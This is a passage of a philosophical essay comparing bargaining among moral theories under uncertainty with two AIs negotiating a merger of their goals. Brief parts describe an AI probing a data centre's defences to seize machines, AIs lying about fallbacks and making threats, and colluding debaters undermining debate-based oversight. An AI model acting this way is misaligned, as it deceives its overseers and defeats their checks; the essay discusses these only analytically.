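Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with the case of Jenny, who has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense moral theory. She faces the two choices from Greaves's example of vote trading. She must either kill one person or let two die, and she must give $1 million either to reducing extinction risk or to local homeless people. Neither choice affects the other. Each cell of the table gives the utilitarian score first and the common-sense score second.

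| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

On utilitarianism, 19 units are at stake in the donation and 1 in the killing. On the common-sense theory, it is the other way round.

Suppose Jenny settles the two choices separately. Each has only two options, and the theories disagree about both, so the Nash rule gives each theory's favourite a chance equal to her credence in that theory. She tosses one fair coin to decide about the killing and another to decide about the money. Her expected score is then 0 on both theories, and she has a one in four chance of killing someone and giving the money to homeless people, which scores −9 on both. The size of the stakes doesn't affect these chances, so she would still toss a fair coin about the killing if letting the two die were better by 19,000 on the common-sense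 theory.

If she settles the choices together, the delegates can trade. Each theory's worst score on the Pareto frontier is −10. Letting the two die and reducing extinction risk scores 9 on both theories, a gain of 19 over that point, whereas the two coin tosses gain only 10 on each. The delegates therefore trade as they did in Greaves's example. The deal remains the Nash solution for any credence in utilitarianism between 0.05 and 0.95. At a credence of 0.9, for example, separate lotteries would have expected scores of 8 on utilitarianism and −8 on the common-sense theory, so both sides would still prefer the deal.

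Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the separate bargains "small-world" models of Jenny's situation and the joint bargain a "grander-world" model. The grandest model would include every choice she will ever face, and nobody could use it, so a practical rule has to work with small worlds. Since there is no privileged way to divide up a life, the rule should give much the same answer under many different divisions, but the Nash rule does not.

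MEC passes it if the choices are separable under every theory, meaning that what Jenny does about one makes no difference to how much the other matters. If we take the scores at face value, letting the two die is better by 0.5 × 19 − 0.5 × 1 = 9, and so is the extinction donation. The expected choiceworthiness of a pair of acts is the sum of the expected choiceworthiness of each, so choosing the best act in each case also gives the best pair. If killing someone meant that Jenny owed her neighbours more help, the choices would not be separable, and she would have to consider them together under MEC as well.

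However, MEC also needs an exchange rate that stays the same across choices. Lockhart's rule, which gives every theory the same range of scores in each choice, sets a new rate every time. Suppose Jenny's credence in utilitarianism rises to 0.51. If she applies Lockhart's rule to each choice separately, she follows utilitarianism both times, so she kills the one and funds work on extinction. If she applies it to the four combinations together, both theories already have a range of 20, and the compromise scores 9 while the utilitarian favourite scores 0.2. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's complaint therefore supports MEC only when the exchange rate is fixed across choices. Normalising over all possible choices would keep the rate constant, but that is no easier than striking a bargain over Jenny's whole life.

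### A distant choice can change the verdict

Including more choices doesn't always make the bargain more sensible. Suppose Jenny will one day face a third choice on which the theories again disagree, with 400 units at stake on the common-sense theory and 1 on utilitarianism. In a bargain over all three, the common-sense delegates get their way on the third choice and the utilitarian delegates get the extinction donation, which leaves only the killing to be settled. The gains, measured from each theory's worst result, are as follows.

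| Act | Utilitarian gain | Common-sense gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let two die | 19 | 419 | 7,961 |
| Kill one | 20 | 400 | 8,000 |

Once the bargain includes the third choice, Jenny should kill someone, although nothing about the killing itself has changed. The common-sense delegates gain so much from the third choice that losing 19 units barely lowers the product. Similarly, Garrabrant's couple chose Atlanta over Boston because Bob already stood to gain so much from California. Under MEC, with the scores taken at face value, the third choice would not affect whether Jenny should kill.

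A defender of the bargain can say that it makes sense by each theory's own standards. The killing accounts for 1 of the 21 units at stake on utilitarianism, or 4.8 per cent, and for 19 of the 420 on the common-sense theory, or 4.5 per cent. Kaczmarek and colleagues find it appropriate, at first sight, to give priority in each choice to the theory on which more is at stake in that choice than in the person's other choices. For Jenny's original pair of choices, this rule would give the compromise without negotiation. But if she measures the stakes as shares of each theory's total, adding the third choice makes the rule favour killing, as the bargain does. It is hard to believe that whether she should kill someone now depends on a decision she may not face for decades.

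### One sitting or many?

A moral parliament that takes one vote at a time has a further problem. Suppose a person divides her credence evenly among three theories, which rank three options as follows:

| Theory | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

When the parliament votes on two options at a time, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two thirds of the delegates. The delegates cannot trade votes because each sitting holds only one vote. If the parliament first votes between two of the options and then puts the winner against the third, the option that enters last always wins. The order of the votes therefore determines the outcome, and Bostrom had no rule for setting it. Newberry and Ord call this kind of cycle a major theoretical defect. The Nash rule would avoid a definite cycle by deciding each pair by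 lottery, giving the option that two theories prefer a two in three chance.

Separate votes can also leave every theory worse off. Suppose there are three theories and three proposals. Each proposal is worth 1 on two of the theories and −5 on the third, which is a different theory each time. If the parliament votes on the proposals separately, each passes by two to one, and every theory ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Delegates who considered the proposals together could agree to reject all three, which would leave every theory at 0.

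Newberry and Ord describe this as a dilemma. Narrow sittings can produce a sequence of decisions that every theory ranks below another available sequence. A single sitting for a whole life would avoid this, but it would have to settle every future choice at once, which nobody can do. They suggest convening the parliament when it seems intuitively appropriate, such as when the moral stakes aren't trivial and the options are fairly clear. Both of Jenny's decisions meet this standard, but she still doesn't know whether they belong in the same sitting.

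Newberry and Ord also think that avoiding fanaticism almost requires intransitivity, and they cite Beckstead's result that any approach to uncertainty is reckless, timid or intransitive. Allocating delegates by credence alone stops high-stakes theories from dominating, but it also means that a narrow sitting can't account for the fact that one choice matters much more to a theory than the next choice does. Newberry and Ord admit that problems of this sort push people towards MEC.

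### Bargaining before knowing the choice

Delegates could also trade by bargaining before they know which choice will arise. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* suggested this, and Cotton-Barratt agreed that the model needed something like it. He had proved with MacAskill and Ord that similar procedures lead to cycles if they start after the choice is known. He thought a similar proof would apply to the parliament, and sketched the cycle among A, B and C to show why.

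In the discussion's worked example, a person has equal credence in two theories and will face either a choice between A and B or a choice between C and D, with equal probability. One theory favours A and C, with 2 units at stake in the first choice and 1 in the second. The other favours B and D, with 1 unit at stake in the first choice and 2 in the second. If the delegates wait to see which choice arises, a coin toss will settle it and each side expects 0.75 units. If they bargain beforehand, they can agree on A for the first choice and D for the second, and each side expects 1 unit.

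In Jenny's case, both sides get something in return for what they give up, but here only one of the choices ever arises. If it is the choice between A and B, the delegates who favour B give up an even chance of getting their way and get nothing in return. Both sides had good reason to agree beforehand, but the losing side now has to keep a promise that can no longer benefit it.

Another commenter proposed adding dummy bills to the agenda whenever there are too few real decisions to trade. The delegates would think the bills were real and trade votes for influence over them. A side with a lot at stake could then get its way on the one real choice, but only by giving the other side worthless votes in return. The commenter admitted that the idea was ugly.

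### Dai's puzzle about the size of the universe

Delegates can also bargain before they know the facts, and Dai posed a puzzle about this in 2014. Cosmologists had once thought the universe might support unlimited computation, but by then the best guess was only about 10¹²⁰ operations before life became impossible. This matters to utilitarians concerned about "astronomical waste", the value lost when resources in space go unused. According to LessWrong's *Astronomical waste*, the best response for a utilitarian is to minimise the risk of missing out on space altogether.

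Dai imagines Tom, a total utilitarian who cares about the far future, and Eve, an egoist who mostly cares about the near future. While they think an enormous universe and a small one are equally likely, they could make a deal. If the universe turns out to be small, Tom gives Eve everything he owns, $1 million. If it is enormous, Eve gives Tom $100,000. Tom accepts because even a little extra money could do vastly more good in the enormous universe.

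The delegates of someone torn between these views could make a similar deal. Suppose she has equal credence in both and thinks each size of universe equally likely. Her resources are worth 1,000 in the large universe and 1 in the small one on utilitarianism, and 1 in either on egoism. If each theory starts with half of her resources and value is proportional to the share it controls, the expected scores are about 250 on utilitarianism and 0.5 on egoism. The Nash solution gives the utilitarian delegates three quarters of the resources in the large universe and none in the small one, which raises the expected scores to about 375 and 0.625.

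Then she learns that the universe is small. Under the deal, utilitarianism no longer influences what she does. Dai noticed that he still seemed to care about astronomical waste, so either his delegates had never bargained or they had missed a good deal. He asked whether he should act as though they had made that deal. He later returned to the idea that a total utilitarian might reason from a deal that "one should have made" in *Beyond Astronomical Waste*.

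The argument for keeping the bargain is that each theory had a higher expected score with it than without it. Dai points out that someone who rules out trade between theories may choose an option even though every theory ranks another at least as high. An agent using the approach to decision theory that Dai calls updateless follows the policy that would have been best to adopt before it learned the facts. Such an agent would keep the bargain despite never having made it, much as Garrabrant's couple move to Atlanta after the job in California falls through.

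But if Tom and Eve never made a deal, Tom doesn't owe Eve his million dollars, because she promised him nothing in return. Similarly, nobody promised the utilitarian delegates more influence in the large universe, and such a promise might have been worthless. One commenter on Dai's puzzle observed that people may be unable to keep up large sacrifices for the distant future. If the person could not have kept her side of the bargain in the large universe, her utilitarian delegates had no reason to agree to it. Learning that the universe is small is also no evidence against utilitarianism. Honoring the imaginary deal would mean that, because of a promise nobody made, she had to ignore a theory she still thinks is as likely as not, which seems a good reason to reject the deal.

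Dai also asked whether delegates should make such deals from now on, since cosmologists may still be wrong. These future deals are easier to accept because the person could bind herself to them. For example, she could put money in a trust that pays different causes depending on what cosmologists discover. Without some such commitment, she would have the same reasons to abandon the deal once she learned the answer.

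Lloyd accepts that the obvious way of bargaining would leave a person under the "dead hand" of her old evidence. He would therefore hold her only to the contracts her delegates would have made earlier if they had known what they know now. This solves Dai's puzzle, because if the utilitarian delegates had known that the universe was small, they would have had nothing to gain by giving up their half, so they would keep their half.

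Lloyd's rule also gives up the benefits of insurance. In the example with equal credences, the expected scores fall back to 250 and 0.5. And if the delegates had known that the choice between A and B would arise, neither side would have conceded it, so the rule undoes the bargain that Cotton-Barratt supported. Lloyd could exempt facts about which choices a person will face, but it is hard to see where to draw the line, because a person who learns that the universe is small also learns that she will never face the choices with the highest utilitarian stakes.

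Dai thinks the puzzle is a problem for MEC as well, and for some versions it is. Suppose the person sets her exchange rate by equalising the theories' root-mean-square stakes across both possible universes. One unit on egoism then counts as much as about 707 on utilitarianism. In the small universe, she would follow egoism unless her credence in utilitarianism were above about 99.86 per cent. Even without any bargaining, her old uncertainty about cosmology would leave utilitarianism with almost no influence on her choice. An exchange rate based on common ground between the theories wouldn't have this effect, because it wouldn't depend on what she once thought possible.

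### A merger has a date

A merger avoids some of these difficulties because the parties make one bargain over everything, at a known time and with the information they have then. Once they have fixed the weights, their successor can make separable choices one at a time and get the same result as considering them together. If Jenny's two theories were AIs and their successor gave them equal weight, it would let the two die and then fund work on extinction. It would do the same with unequal weights, as long as the larger was less than 19 times the smaller.

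The parents' expectations about future choices still matter, but only because they affect the weights. If the parents expected the third choice, with 400 units at stake for one parent, the Nash solution would give weights of 1/20 and 1/400, a ratio of 20 to 1. The successor would then kill the one, and it would keep those weights even if the third choice never arose.

The terms that the parent AIs will accept depend on the evidence they have when they sign. Suppose the theorem-proving AI values computing time a thousand times as much in a large universe as in a small one, while the forecasting AI values it equally in both. If neither knows the size of the universe, both can gain from a deal that gives the theorem-proving AI most of the time in a large universe and the forecasting AI all of it in a small one. If they first learn that the universe is small, the theorem-proving AI will refuse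 those terms because they would give it nothing. Both therefore have a reason to sign before they find out, though an AI with private evidence about the size of the universe might pretend to be as uncertain as the other.

If the universe turns out to be small, the theorem-proving AI's goal loses out under a contract that the AI signed and expected to benefit from. A person has signed no such contract, and there is no obvious date for one. Her delegates might make a different deal when she is 20 than when she is 40, because her evidence, and perhaps her credences, will have changed. Lloyd's rule removes the need for a date by always using her current evidence. That rule would not suit two merging AIs, because it would cancel their insurance as soon as one of them needed it.

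## Do the weights mean the same in a divided mind and in a merger?

The donor's credence of 0.6 in the human-only theory is her estimate of how likely the theory is to be true. If the theorem-proving AI enters a merger with a weight of 0.6, that weight reflects the AI's power, what it could get without a deal, the units of its utility function and perhaps its skill as a negotiator. It isn't an estimate of how likely proving theorems is to be the right goal.

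This difference doesn't show in the formula for the weighted sum. Critch proves that a policy lies on the Pareto frontier for two parties exactly when it is the best policy for a single agent who thinks a coin, with the parties' weights as its chances, has already determined whose outlook is correct. A successor with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 therefore chooses as the donor would under MEC with the same scores. Critch finds it "a bit unnatural" to read the weights as beliefs, because the coin is a fiction. The fiction is harmless while the weights stay fixed, but it becomes misleading once we ask what could change them.

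### What the donor can learn

Suppose the donor can fund only malaria nets (A), which score 10 on the human-only theory and 0 on the all-animals theory, or the hen campaign (C), which scores 0 and 10. Suppose too that both theories use the same scale. If she acts now, under MEC she should fund the nets, with an expected score of 6. If she could first find out which theory is true, she would score 10 either way, so finding out would raise her expected score by 4.

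MacAskill and colleagues value moral information by taking the expected choiceworthiness of the best decision a person could make with it and subtracting that of the best decision without it. The information is worth nothing if it couldn't change her choice. It is also worth less when a good compromise is available. If the donor can fund the veterinary service (B), her expected choiceworthiness is already 7.6, so finding out the truth is worth only 2.4.

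Studying moral philosophy won't make her certain. If it would point her to the true theory 80 per cent of the time, then with only A and C available she would expect 8 after studying, and the study would be worth 2. If studying were right only 60 per cent of the time, it would be worth nothing, because a result in favour of the all-animals theory would only make her credences equal, which gives her no reason to switch.

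MacAskill and colleagues apply the method to the head of a foundation with $10 million to give away. Every $100 spent on malaria nets provides one year of healthy human life, and every $100 spent on campaigning gets 3,800 hens out of cages. She is 99 per cent sure that helping the hens has no value, and has 1 per cent credence that helping one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The nets provide 100,000 years and the campaign an expected 38,000, so MEC favours the nets. But if she learned that the hens do matter, she could switch to the campaign and do 3.7 million years' more good. A 1 per cent chance of that is worth 37,000 years, which would cost $3.7 million to provide with nets. The information is worth less if she has to rely on the majority opinion of philosophers.

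| How often the majority opinion is right | Value of finding it out |
|---|---|
| Always | $3.7 million |
| 90 per cent of the time | $2.3 million |
| 75 per cent of the time | $0.3 million |
| 70 per cent of the time | Nothing |

A merged AI with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would also score 6 by choosing A over C, but no moral inquiry could raise that to 10. It can learn facts, such as which machines are best for forecasting. But even a brilliant argument that forecasts matter more than theorems wouldn't change its weights, because its parents never made them depend on arguments. If one parent discovered that it could have held out for a larger weight, that would show it had made a poor bargain, but the merged AI's weights would still be correct, because only the agreement makes them correct.

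Studying helps the donor because she thinks she is more likely to find good arguments for a theory if it is true. Two parents with the same beliefs agree on how probable each observation is, so nothing their successor observes can favour one parent's goal over the other's.

### Would delegates vote to study?

It is less clear whether a moral parliament can value moral inquiry. Plant raises the problem for his own bargaining approach, because each delegate is certain of one theory. In his example, a philanthropist has 40 per cent credence in a theory that favours AI safety and 60 per cent in one that favours poverty relief. She suspects studying more philosophy would leave her with 50 per cent in each. Plant says the AI-safety delegates could only lose from this and the poverty delegates could only gain, but on his numbers the reverse is true. Either way, one side would oppose the study. Plant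 isn't sure whether the stronger side would block it or the side in favour would use its own share of the philanthropist's time to study.

A more basic problem with the example is that if she expects study to bring her to 50 per cent, and trusts it, she should move to 50 per cent now. An inquiry she considers fair could move her in either direction, while delegates who are certain of their theory should each expect the inquiry to favour their own theory.

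The donor's study is right 80 per cent of the time. The human-only delegates think it has an 80 per cent chance of raising their theory's credence from 0.6 to 0.86 and a 20 per cent chance of lowering it to 0.27, so they expect an average of 0.74. By the same reasoning, the all-animals delegates expect their theory's credence to rise from 0.4 to 0.61. Both groups would vote for the study if it were cheap enough.

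But the donor can't share their reason, because each group is sure that it is right. Plant suggests adding undecided delegates, who would use the study to form a view. They would be more like the donor, but someone would have to specify how they vote before they have made up their minds. If they vote for the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, part of the parliament is following MEC.

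### Fallbacks, lies and threats

The AIs can investigate what each of them would get without a deal, because it is a matter of fact. The theorem-proving AI can test the data centre's defences and estimate its chance of seizing the machines, and its estimate can be wrong. The donor can't investigate the disagreement point for her theories in this way, because it is a modelling choice.

The AIs' fallbacks limit the terms they will accept. Critch points out that a policy of serving one party and ignoring the other is on the Pareto frontier, but two nations would be unlikely to agree to it. The donor's credence in a theory has no such limit. If the donor came to think the all-animals theory was almost certainly false, the theory's delegates couldn't refuse to take part.

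Because fallbacks matter, the parties have a reason to lie about them, and Critch lists this among the problems his work leaves open. When the two AIs divided computing time with equal power and no fallbacks, each got half. If the first convinces the second that it could keep a quarter of the time without a deal, its share rises to 0.71, even if the claim is false. If both lie and each claims that it could keep 60 per cent of the time without a deal, no division gives both of them that much, so the talks fail and both get nothing.

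Parties to a merger can also lie about what they want. An AI could ask for twice as many machines as it can use, then give up the extra ones in exchange for a real concession. Critch adds that parties may misreport their beliefs to exaggerate how much the machine's decisions will affect them.

The donor can rule all this out by stipulating that her delegates are honest. She knows as much as they do about what each theory implies, so they have nothing to hide from her. In the versions by Bostrom and by Newberry and Ord, the only deception is that the person misleads the delegates about how she will count their votes.

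Threats are harder for the AIs to deal with. Suppose the forecasting AI says that it will erase the other's proofs if the talks fail, and that it would lose nothing by doing so. The theorem-proving AI cares about those proofs, so its fallback drops from 0 to, say, −0.5. If it believes the threat, the Nash solution gives it 0.35 of the computing time instead of half, and its weight in the successor is about 0.74 times the other's instead of equal to it.

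Weighing a moral theory this way would be perverse. If the human-only delegates could threaten cruelty to hens, the all-animals theory would lose influence because it condemns such cruelty so strongly, even though the threat is no evidence that the theory is false.

One possible safeguard is to treat every outcome worse than the disagreement point as equal to that point. Threats to do something worse would then have no effect, but neither would real risks of a worse outcome. If the disagreement point is 0, a delegate would value an even chance of 10 or −100 as an even chance of 10 or 0, and might vote for it. The donor can avoid this problem by banning threats instead. An AI could commit itself to ignoring threats, but that protects it only if its rival believes the commitment before making the threat.

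### If moral judgements are desires

The contrast so far assumes that the donor's credences are beliefs. Non-cognitivists hold that moral judgements are desires or similar attitudes. If they are right, the 0.6 may measure how strongly the human-only theory motivates her, which seems closer to an AI's power in a merger than to a probability.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that this view cannot easily explain moral uncertainty. A person can be unsure that autonomy has great value and quite sure that bodily pleasure has moderate value. Her confidence and the amount of value are separate quantities, but a desire seems to have only one strength.

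MEC might need only one quantity, because its formula uses only the product of credence and choiceworthiness. A credence of 0.6 with 10 units at stake and a credence of 0.1 with 60 units at stake both give 6. But in a parliament of 100 delegates, the first theory would have 60 seats and the second 10, so a non-cognitivist who recognises only one strength couldn't say how many seats to give each theory. The merged AI also lacks a second quantity, since doubling a parent's weight and halving its utilities leaves the AI's choices unchanged.

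Non-cognitivists have tried to find the missing quantity. One proposal is that Mary's certainty that she should keep her promises is the strength of her desire to have the desire to keep them. MacAskill and colleagues object that if a demon were going to harm her family unless she wanted to keep her promises, she would strongly desire to have that desire without being any more certain that promises matter.

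The philosopher James Lenman identifies a person's certainty that she should keep her promises with her belief that a better informed and cleverer version of herself would want her to keep them. On this view, she can learn more about what that version of herself would want. But MacAskill and colleagues object that she could know exactly what it would want and still wonder whether it was right.

Michael Ridge, another philosopher, therefore adds a second factor, the strength of her desire to do what such an adviser would approve of, relative to her other desires. MacAskill and colleagues reply that falling in love would then make her less certain about morality, because her new desires would make this one relatively weaker. If Ridge used the desire's absolute strength instead, depression could have the same effect.

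Sepielli's version represents certainty by how strongly a person is "for" blaming an act, and importance by how severe the blame would be. But listlessness could weaken the attitude of being for blame too. It is also hard to see how someone could compare the strength of that attitude with her confidence that 2 + 2 = 4, even though people can be more certain of arithmetic than of utilitarianism.

MacAskill and colleagues don't claim to have shown that every non-cognitivist account must fail. If Ridge's account were correct, the donor's weights would resemble the AIs' in one important way, since one motive would lose weight merely because another had grown stronger, as happens with bargaining power but not with evidence. Even then, she would have no real disagreement point, because her concern for hens isn't a separate party that could leave the negotiations with £400.

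Lenman's account also suggests that the contrast doesn't depend on one party being human. An AI that wanted whatever an improved version of itself would want could be wrong about its goal, so it would have a reason to investigate before merging. The theorem-proving and forecasting AIs have nothing to learn about their goals because neither doubts its own.

### When the weights change

Evidence can change the parents' weights if they have different beliefs. Critch showed that an efficient successor gives more weight to whichever parent predicts better, using the same arithmetic that updates credences. When the two AIs disagreed about next summer's weather, for example, a wet summer shifted the weights in favour of the theorem-proving AI. The successor was settling a bet that both parents had accepted, not correcting a mistake in its original weights. A wet summer is no evidence that theorems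 matter more than forecasts, though Critch suggests that a person who unknowingly followed such a policy might feel that she was finding the answer to a moral question. A parent might also give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, whereas a moral theory can't gain credence by trading.

Szabo and Modgil use a different kind of weight for the firefighting robot that must save either insulin or a patient. Their credences mainly represent the share of people who support each theory, adjusted for how reliably the robot can apply that theory to each action. In the case where both theories favour saving the insulin but MEC recommends saving the patient, the robot has too little computing power for act utilitarian calculations. The other theory has a simple rule about saving lives, which the robot can apply to the patient but not to the insulin, so that theory counts for more when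 the robot assesses saving the patient.

Szabo and Modgil prove that the same can happen under a whole class of rules if context can shift the credences for each action freely enough. They don't consider this a defect, and compare it to admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. Women did about as well as men or better within most departments, but men had a higher acceptance rate overall, mainly because women more often applied to departments that were harder to get into.

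The comparison seems to count against them. Each department's figures are a better guide to whether Berkeley's departments favoured men than the overall rate is. By the same reasoning, the robot should follow the verdict that both theories share. Its lack of computing power is a reason to doubt its estimate of what utilitarianism recommends, but it doesn't make utilitarianism less likely to be true for one room than for the other.

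Two AIs negotiating a merger would have no reason to accept weights that worked this way. If both preferred the same plan, neither would gain from a contract that let their successor choose a plan they both thought was worse.

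## Is a merged AI one agent with a fixed moral parliament?

Once the theorem-proving and forecasting AIs have merged, their successor can rank plans by giving each one a single score. With weights of 0.5 each, plan A scores 5, plan B 7.5, plan C 5 and plan D 5.5. Two people could agree on these scores and still disagree about how many agents there are and whether the original AIs' goals still have anything like seats in a parliament.

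### Three descriptions of the successor

The simplest description is that the merged AI is one agent with one goal, and the parliament is only part of its history. The parents could have copied the four final scores into the successor's code and deleted the two columns they came from, and the successor would still choose plan B. It needs no record of the bargaining to do so.

But real plans don't come with scores, so when someone proposes a plan the parents never considered, the successor has to work out how well it would do for theorems and for forecasts, and then combine the two. If it stores the parents' utility functions separately, each function gives every new option a score, as an honest delegate would under range voting. The successor can also explain its choice of plan B by citing the 8 and the 7. This makes it look like one agent with a parliament whose seats never change.

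A merged AI could also be several agents acting under a treaty. This description suits the variant of merging that Dai suggested for minds that can't combine, in which each rewrites itself to maximise the same weighted sum. The two programs then keep running separately, and they share a goal only because they made an agreement and verified it. If one of them had only pretended to rewrite itself, it would act on its old goal again as soon as doing so was to its advantage.

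A commenter in a forum discussion of mergers thought there was no point in counting the agents, because two AIs that can communicate are already indistinguishable from one AI with a different utility function. On this view, some single AI would choose the same strategy that the paperclip and staple AIs would choose together.

In one sense this is trivially true, because any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that gives 1 to whatever happens and 0 to everything else. But if the function has to be a positively weighted sum of the two AIs' own goals, the claim is false whenever talks fail. In the earlier example, both AIs preferred a coin toss to war, so no such sum would favour war. AIs that can talk can also lie to each other, and then they may fight even though both would have preferred a deal.

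Whether several models count as one agent also matters in practice. In a safety method called debate, two AI models argue against each other in front of a judge, who relies on each to expose the other's mistakes. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) points out that if the debaters colluded, they would in effect form one collective agent pursuing something other than the truth. The judge would still hear two models but could no longer rely on them to check each other. The paper offers a way to ask when a group of language models acts as if it were a single agent with a coherent goal. If communication alone made a group one agent, the answer would be the same for every group whose members communicate.

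### What makes an agent one?

Philosophers have asked the same question about people. Korsgaard, in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*, argues that a person is one agent for practical reasons. She imagines that the two halves of someone's brain disagree and each sends its own orders to the limbs. Neither half can get anything done until they agree, because they share one body. She also argues that deliberation unifies a person. When people deliberate, they choose among their desires for reasons instead of just waiting to see which desire wins, as if something over and above the desires were making the choice.

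The successor seems to qualify as one agent, because it has one set of machines to allocate and one principle for allocating them. A parliament could also qualify. Korsgaard compares a person to a state, which exists once its citizens have adopted a way of resolving conflicts, making decisions and planning for the future. A merged AI that debated and voted before each decision would be one agent in this sense, as long as the vote always produced a decision. Korsgaard also says that two people who can communicate can become a single agent for a given activity. Two AIs with a treaty about one project might therefore be one agent when they work on it and two agents the rest of the time.

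In *The Bounds of Agency*, Rovane argues that identity depends on a commitment to achieve overall rational unity within a point of view. She concludes that many human beings could make up one group person, and that one human being could contain several persons. If she is right, the number of machines doesn't determine the number of agents. Two programs on different continents would be one agent if they deliberated together, using every consideration about theorems and forecasts, and acted on the result. There might also be two agents within a single program on one machine, if it ran two planners that each argued for its own plan and then voted.

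We could tell these cases apart by asking why the AI chose plan B. If it deliberated as one agent, its reason is that B does nearly as well as the best plan for each goal. If two planners voted, each had its own reason, but the only explanation for the program's overall choice is the result of the vote. A successor that maximises a weighted sum fits the first case, because it weighs gains in theorems against losses in forecasts before it chooses.

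A group can be an agent without its members ceasing to be agents. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives a definition by Christian List, who developed a theory of group agents with Philip Pettit. An intentional agent represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and can act on both. List thinks suitably organised firms, courts and states are agents in this sense. A court can be an agent while each of its judges is one too, so two AIs under a treaty might be two agents and also form a third.

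List's definition is harder for a badly designed parliament to meet. The assembly that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A had no settled view of how it would like things to be. A weighted sum can't produce such a cycle because it gives each option one number.

The closest human parallel to a merger is a thought experiment in which two people's bodies grow together while they are unconscious, and one person wakes up. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) suggests that this person would keep the original people's compatible desires. If one of them likes Palladio and plans to visit Venice, and the other likes Giotto and plans to visit Padua, the new person has both tastes and both plans. Incompatible desires cancel out if they are equally strong. If they are not, the stronger desire becomes weaker. If one always voted Labour and the other always voted Conservative, the new person is a floating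 voter.

In a weighted sum, the parents' opposing desires partly or fully cancel. Suppose one parent's utility function is a + z and the other's is b − z, so they disagree completely about z. With weights of 0.5 each, the successor's function is 0.5a + 0.5b, and z cancels out. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.6a + 0.4b + 0.2z, so the successor keeps a weaker version of the first parent's desire for z.

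A floating voter is different from a parliament with one Labour and one Conservative member. The members' votes also cancel out, but each member still wants to win and would give up something on another issue to do so, whereas the floating voter has nothing to trade. Similarly, a successor with equal weights wouldn't spend any computing time on z, though both its parents cared about it. This counts against the idea that the parents' goals still have delegates inside the successor.

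Parfit doesn't think fusing would clearly be a kind of death. Many people welcome treatments that change some of their desires, and someone about to fuse could choose a partner as carefully as someone about to marry. He concludes that survival can be a matter of degree. Each parent AI might therefore survive in part, particularly if the successor inherits its memories and information, as Dai proposed. But the weights wouldn't measure how much of each parent survived, because they depend on the units in which the parents stated their utilities.

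Parfit (1987) discusses Gillett's objection that fusion is hard even to imagine. Fusion is easier to imagine for AIs with explicit utility functions, since combining their goals only takes arithmetic. Combining their skills and habits of reasoning might be much harder.

### Could anyone work out who had the seats?

Let x be the computing time spent on theorems and y the time spent on forecasts. The next table shows two pairs of parents whose successors give each parent a weight of 0.5.

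| Pair | One parent's utility | Other parent's utility | Successor's utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 2x | 2y | x + y |
| Overlapping parents | x + 2y | x | x + y |

Each specialist cares about one task. In the overlapping pair, both parents care about theorems, and one of them cares about forecasts even more. The successors have the same utility function, so they would make the same choices in every situation, and nobody could tell from their behaviour which pair built which.

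Both functions could come from a Nash bargain. Suppose each pair has one unit of computing time to divide, the parents have equal bargaining power, and neither gets anything without a deal. The specialists split the time evenly, and each gains 2 × 0.5 = 1. The overlapping parents maximise x(x + 2y), which equals x(2 − x) when y = 1 − x. This is highest when all the time goes to theorems, and each parent again gains 1. A parent's weight is its bargaining power divided by its gain, so the weights are equal for both pairs. The two pairs reach very different agreements, but the difference can't be inferred from their merged functions.

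If the parliament still met and had another unit of computing time to bargain over, the overlapping parents' delegates would again give it all to theorems, while the specialists' delegates would split it. The result of bargaining depends on which parents the delegates represent, but a successor that maximises x + y would make the same choice whichever parents it came from.

Reading the successor's code might reveal more than watching its behavior. But a programmer could build either successor with one module for theorems and another for forecasts, and those modules would not match the goals of the overlapping parents.

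Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, prove a similar result for a different kind of composite agent. They treat an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, on the assumption that an agent favours the outcomes it makes likely. To combine two agents, they raise each one's probability for an outcome to the power of its weight, multiply the results and rescale them so that the probabilities add up to 1:

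P(o) ∝ P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂

Here P₁ and P₂ are the members' distributions, β₁ and β₂ are their weights, and P is the composite. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the members' utilities, where a member's utility is the logarithm of the probability it assigns. Lee and colleagues chose this measure because language models are usually trained to give high log probability to their training text.

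They prove that any agent that gives every outcome some chance can be split in this way into any number of members from two up, all different from one another. This holds even if someone chooses the weights in advance, provided that at least two are above zero. We therefore can't tell from the composite's behaviour even how many members it has.

In the invented example below, two different pairs of equally weighted members produce the same composite, which chooses plan A 4.1 per cent of the time, plan B 91.8 per cent and plan C 4.1 per cent. The last two columns give each member's expected log probability when it acts alone and when the composite acts. Numbers closer to zero are better.

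| Member | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Score alone | Score in the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair: leans towards theorems | 8% | 90% | 2% | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| First pair: leans towards forecasts | 2% | 90% | 8% | −0.38 | −0.36 |
| Second pair: firm about plan B | 2.1% | 95.7% | 2.1% | −0.21 | −0.35 |
| Second pair: less firm about plan B | 7.5% | 84.9% | 7.5% | −0.53 | −0.36 |

Lee and colleagues say that a member benefits from joining if it scores higher in the composite than alone. Both members of the first pair benefit, but in the second pair one benefits and the other loses. So whether merging suited every member depends on which members we imagine the composite has.

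Some mergers can't benefit every member. Lee and colleagues prove that two different members can't both benefit if there are only two outcomes, and that for some sets of members, no choice of positive weights benefits everyone. Everyone also can't benefit if the composite averages the members' probabilities, which amounts to picking one member at random to decide. The mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues fitted to language models works this way.

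They also show that an agent can benefit from joining a composite while one of its own subagents loses. An AI with several drives might therefore gain from a merger that is bad for one of them, so both parent AIs may agree to a merger that some of their subagents would not accept.

These benefits aren't gains from trade, though. Both members of the first pair benefit because the composite chooses plan B slightly more often than they did, and either could have achieved that alone by choosing plan B every time. Lee and colleagues also say that the members in their model don't have to correspond to any identifiable circuit or persona inside a trained network.

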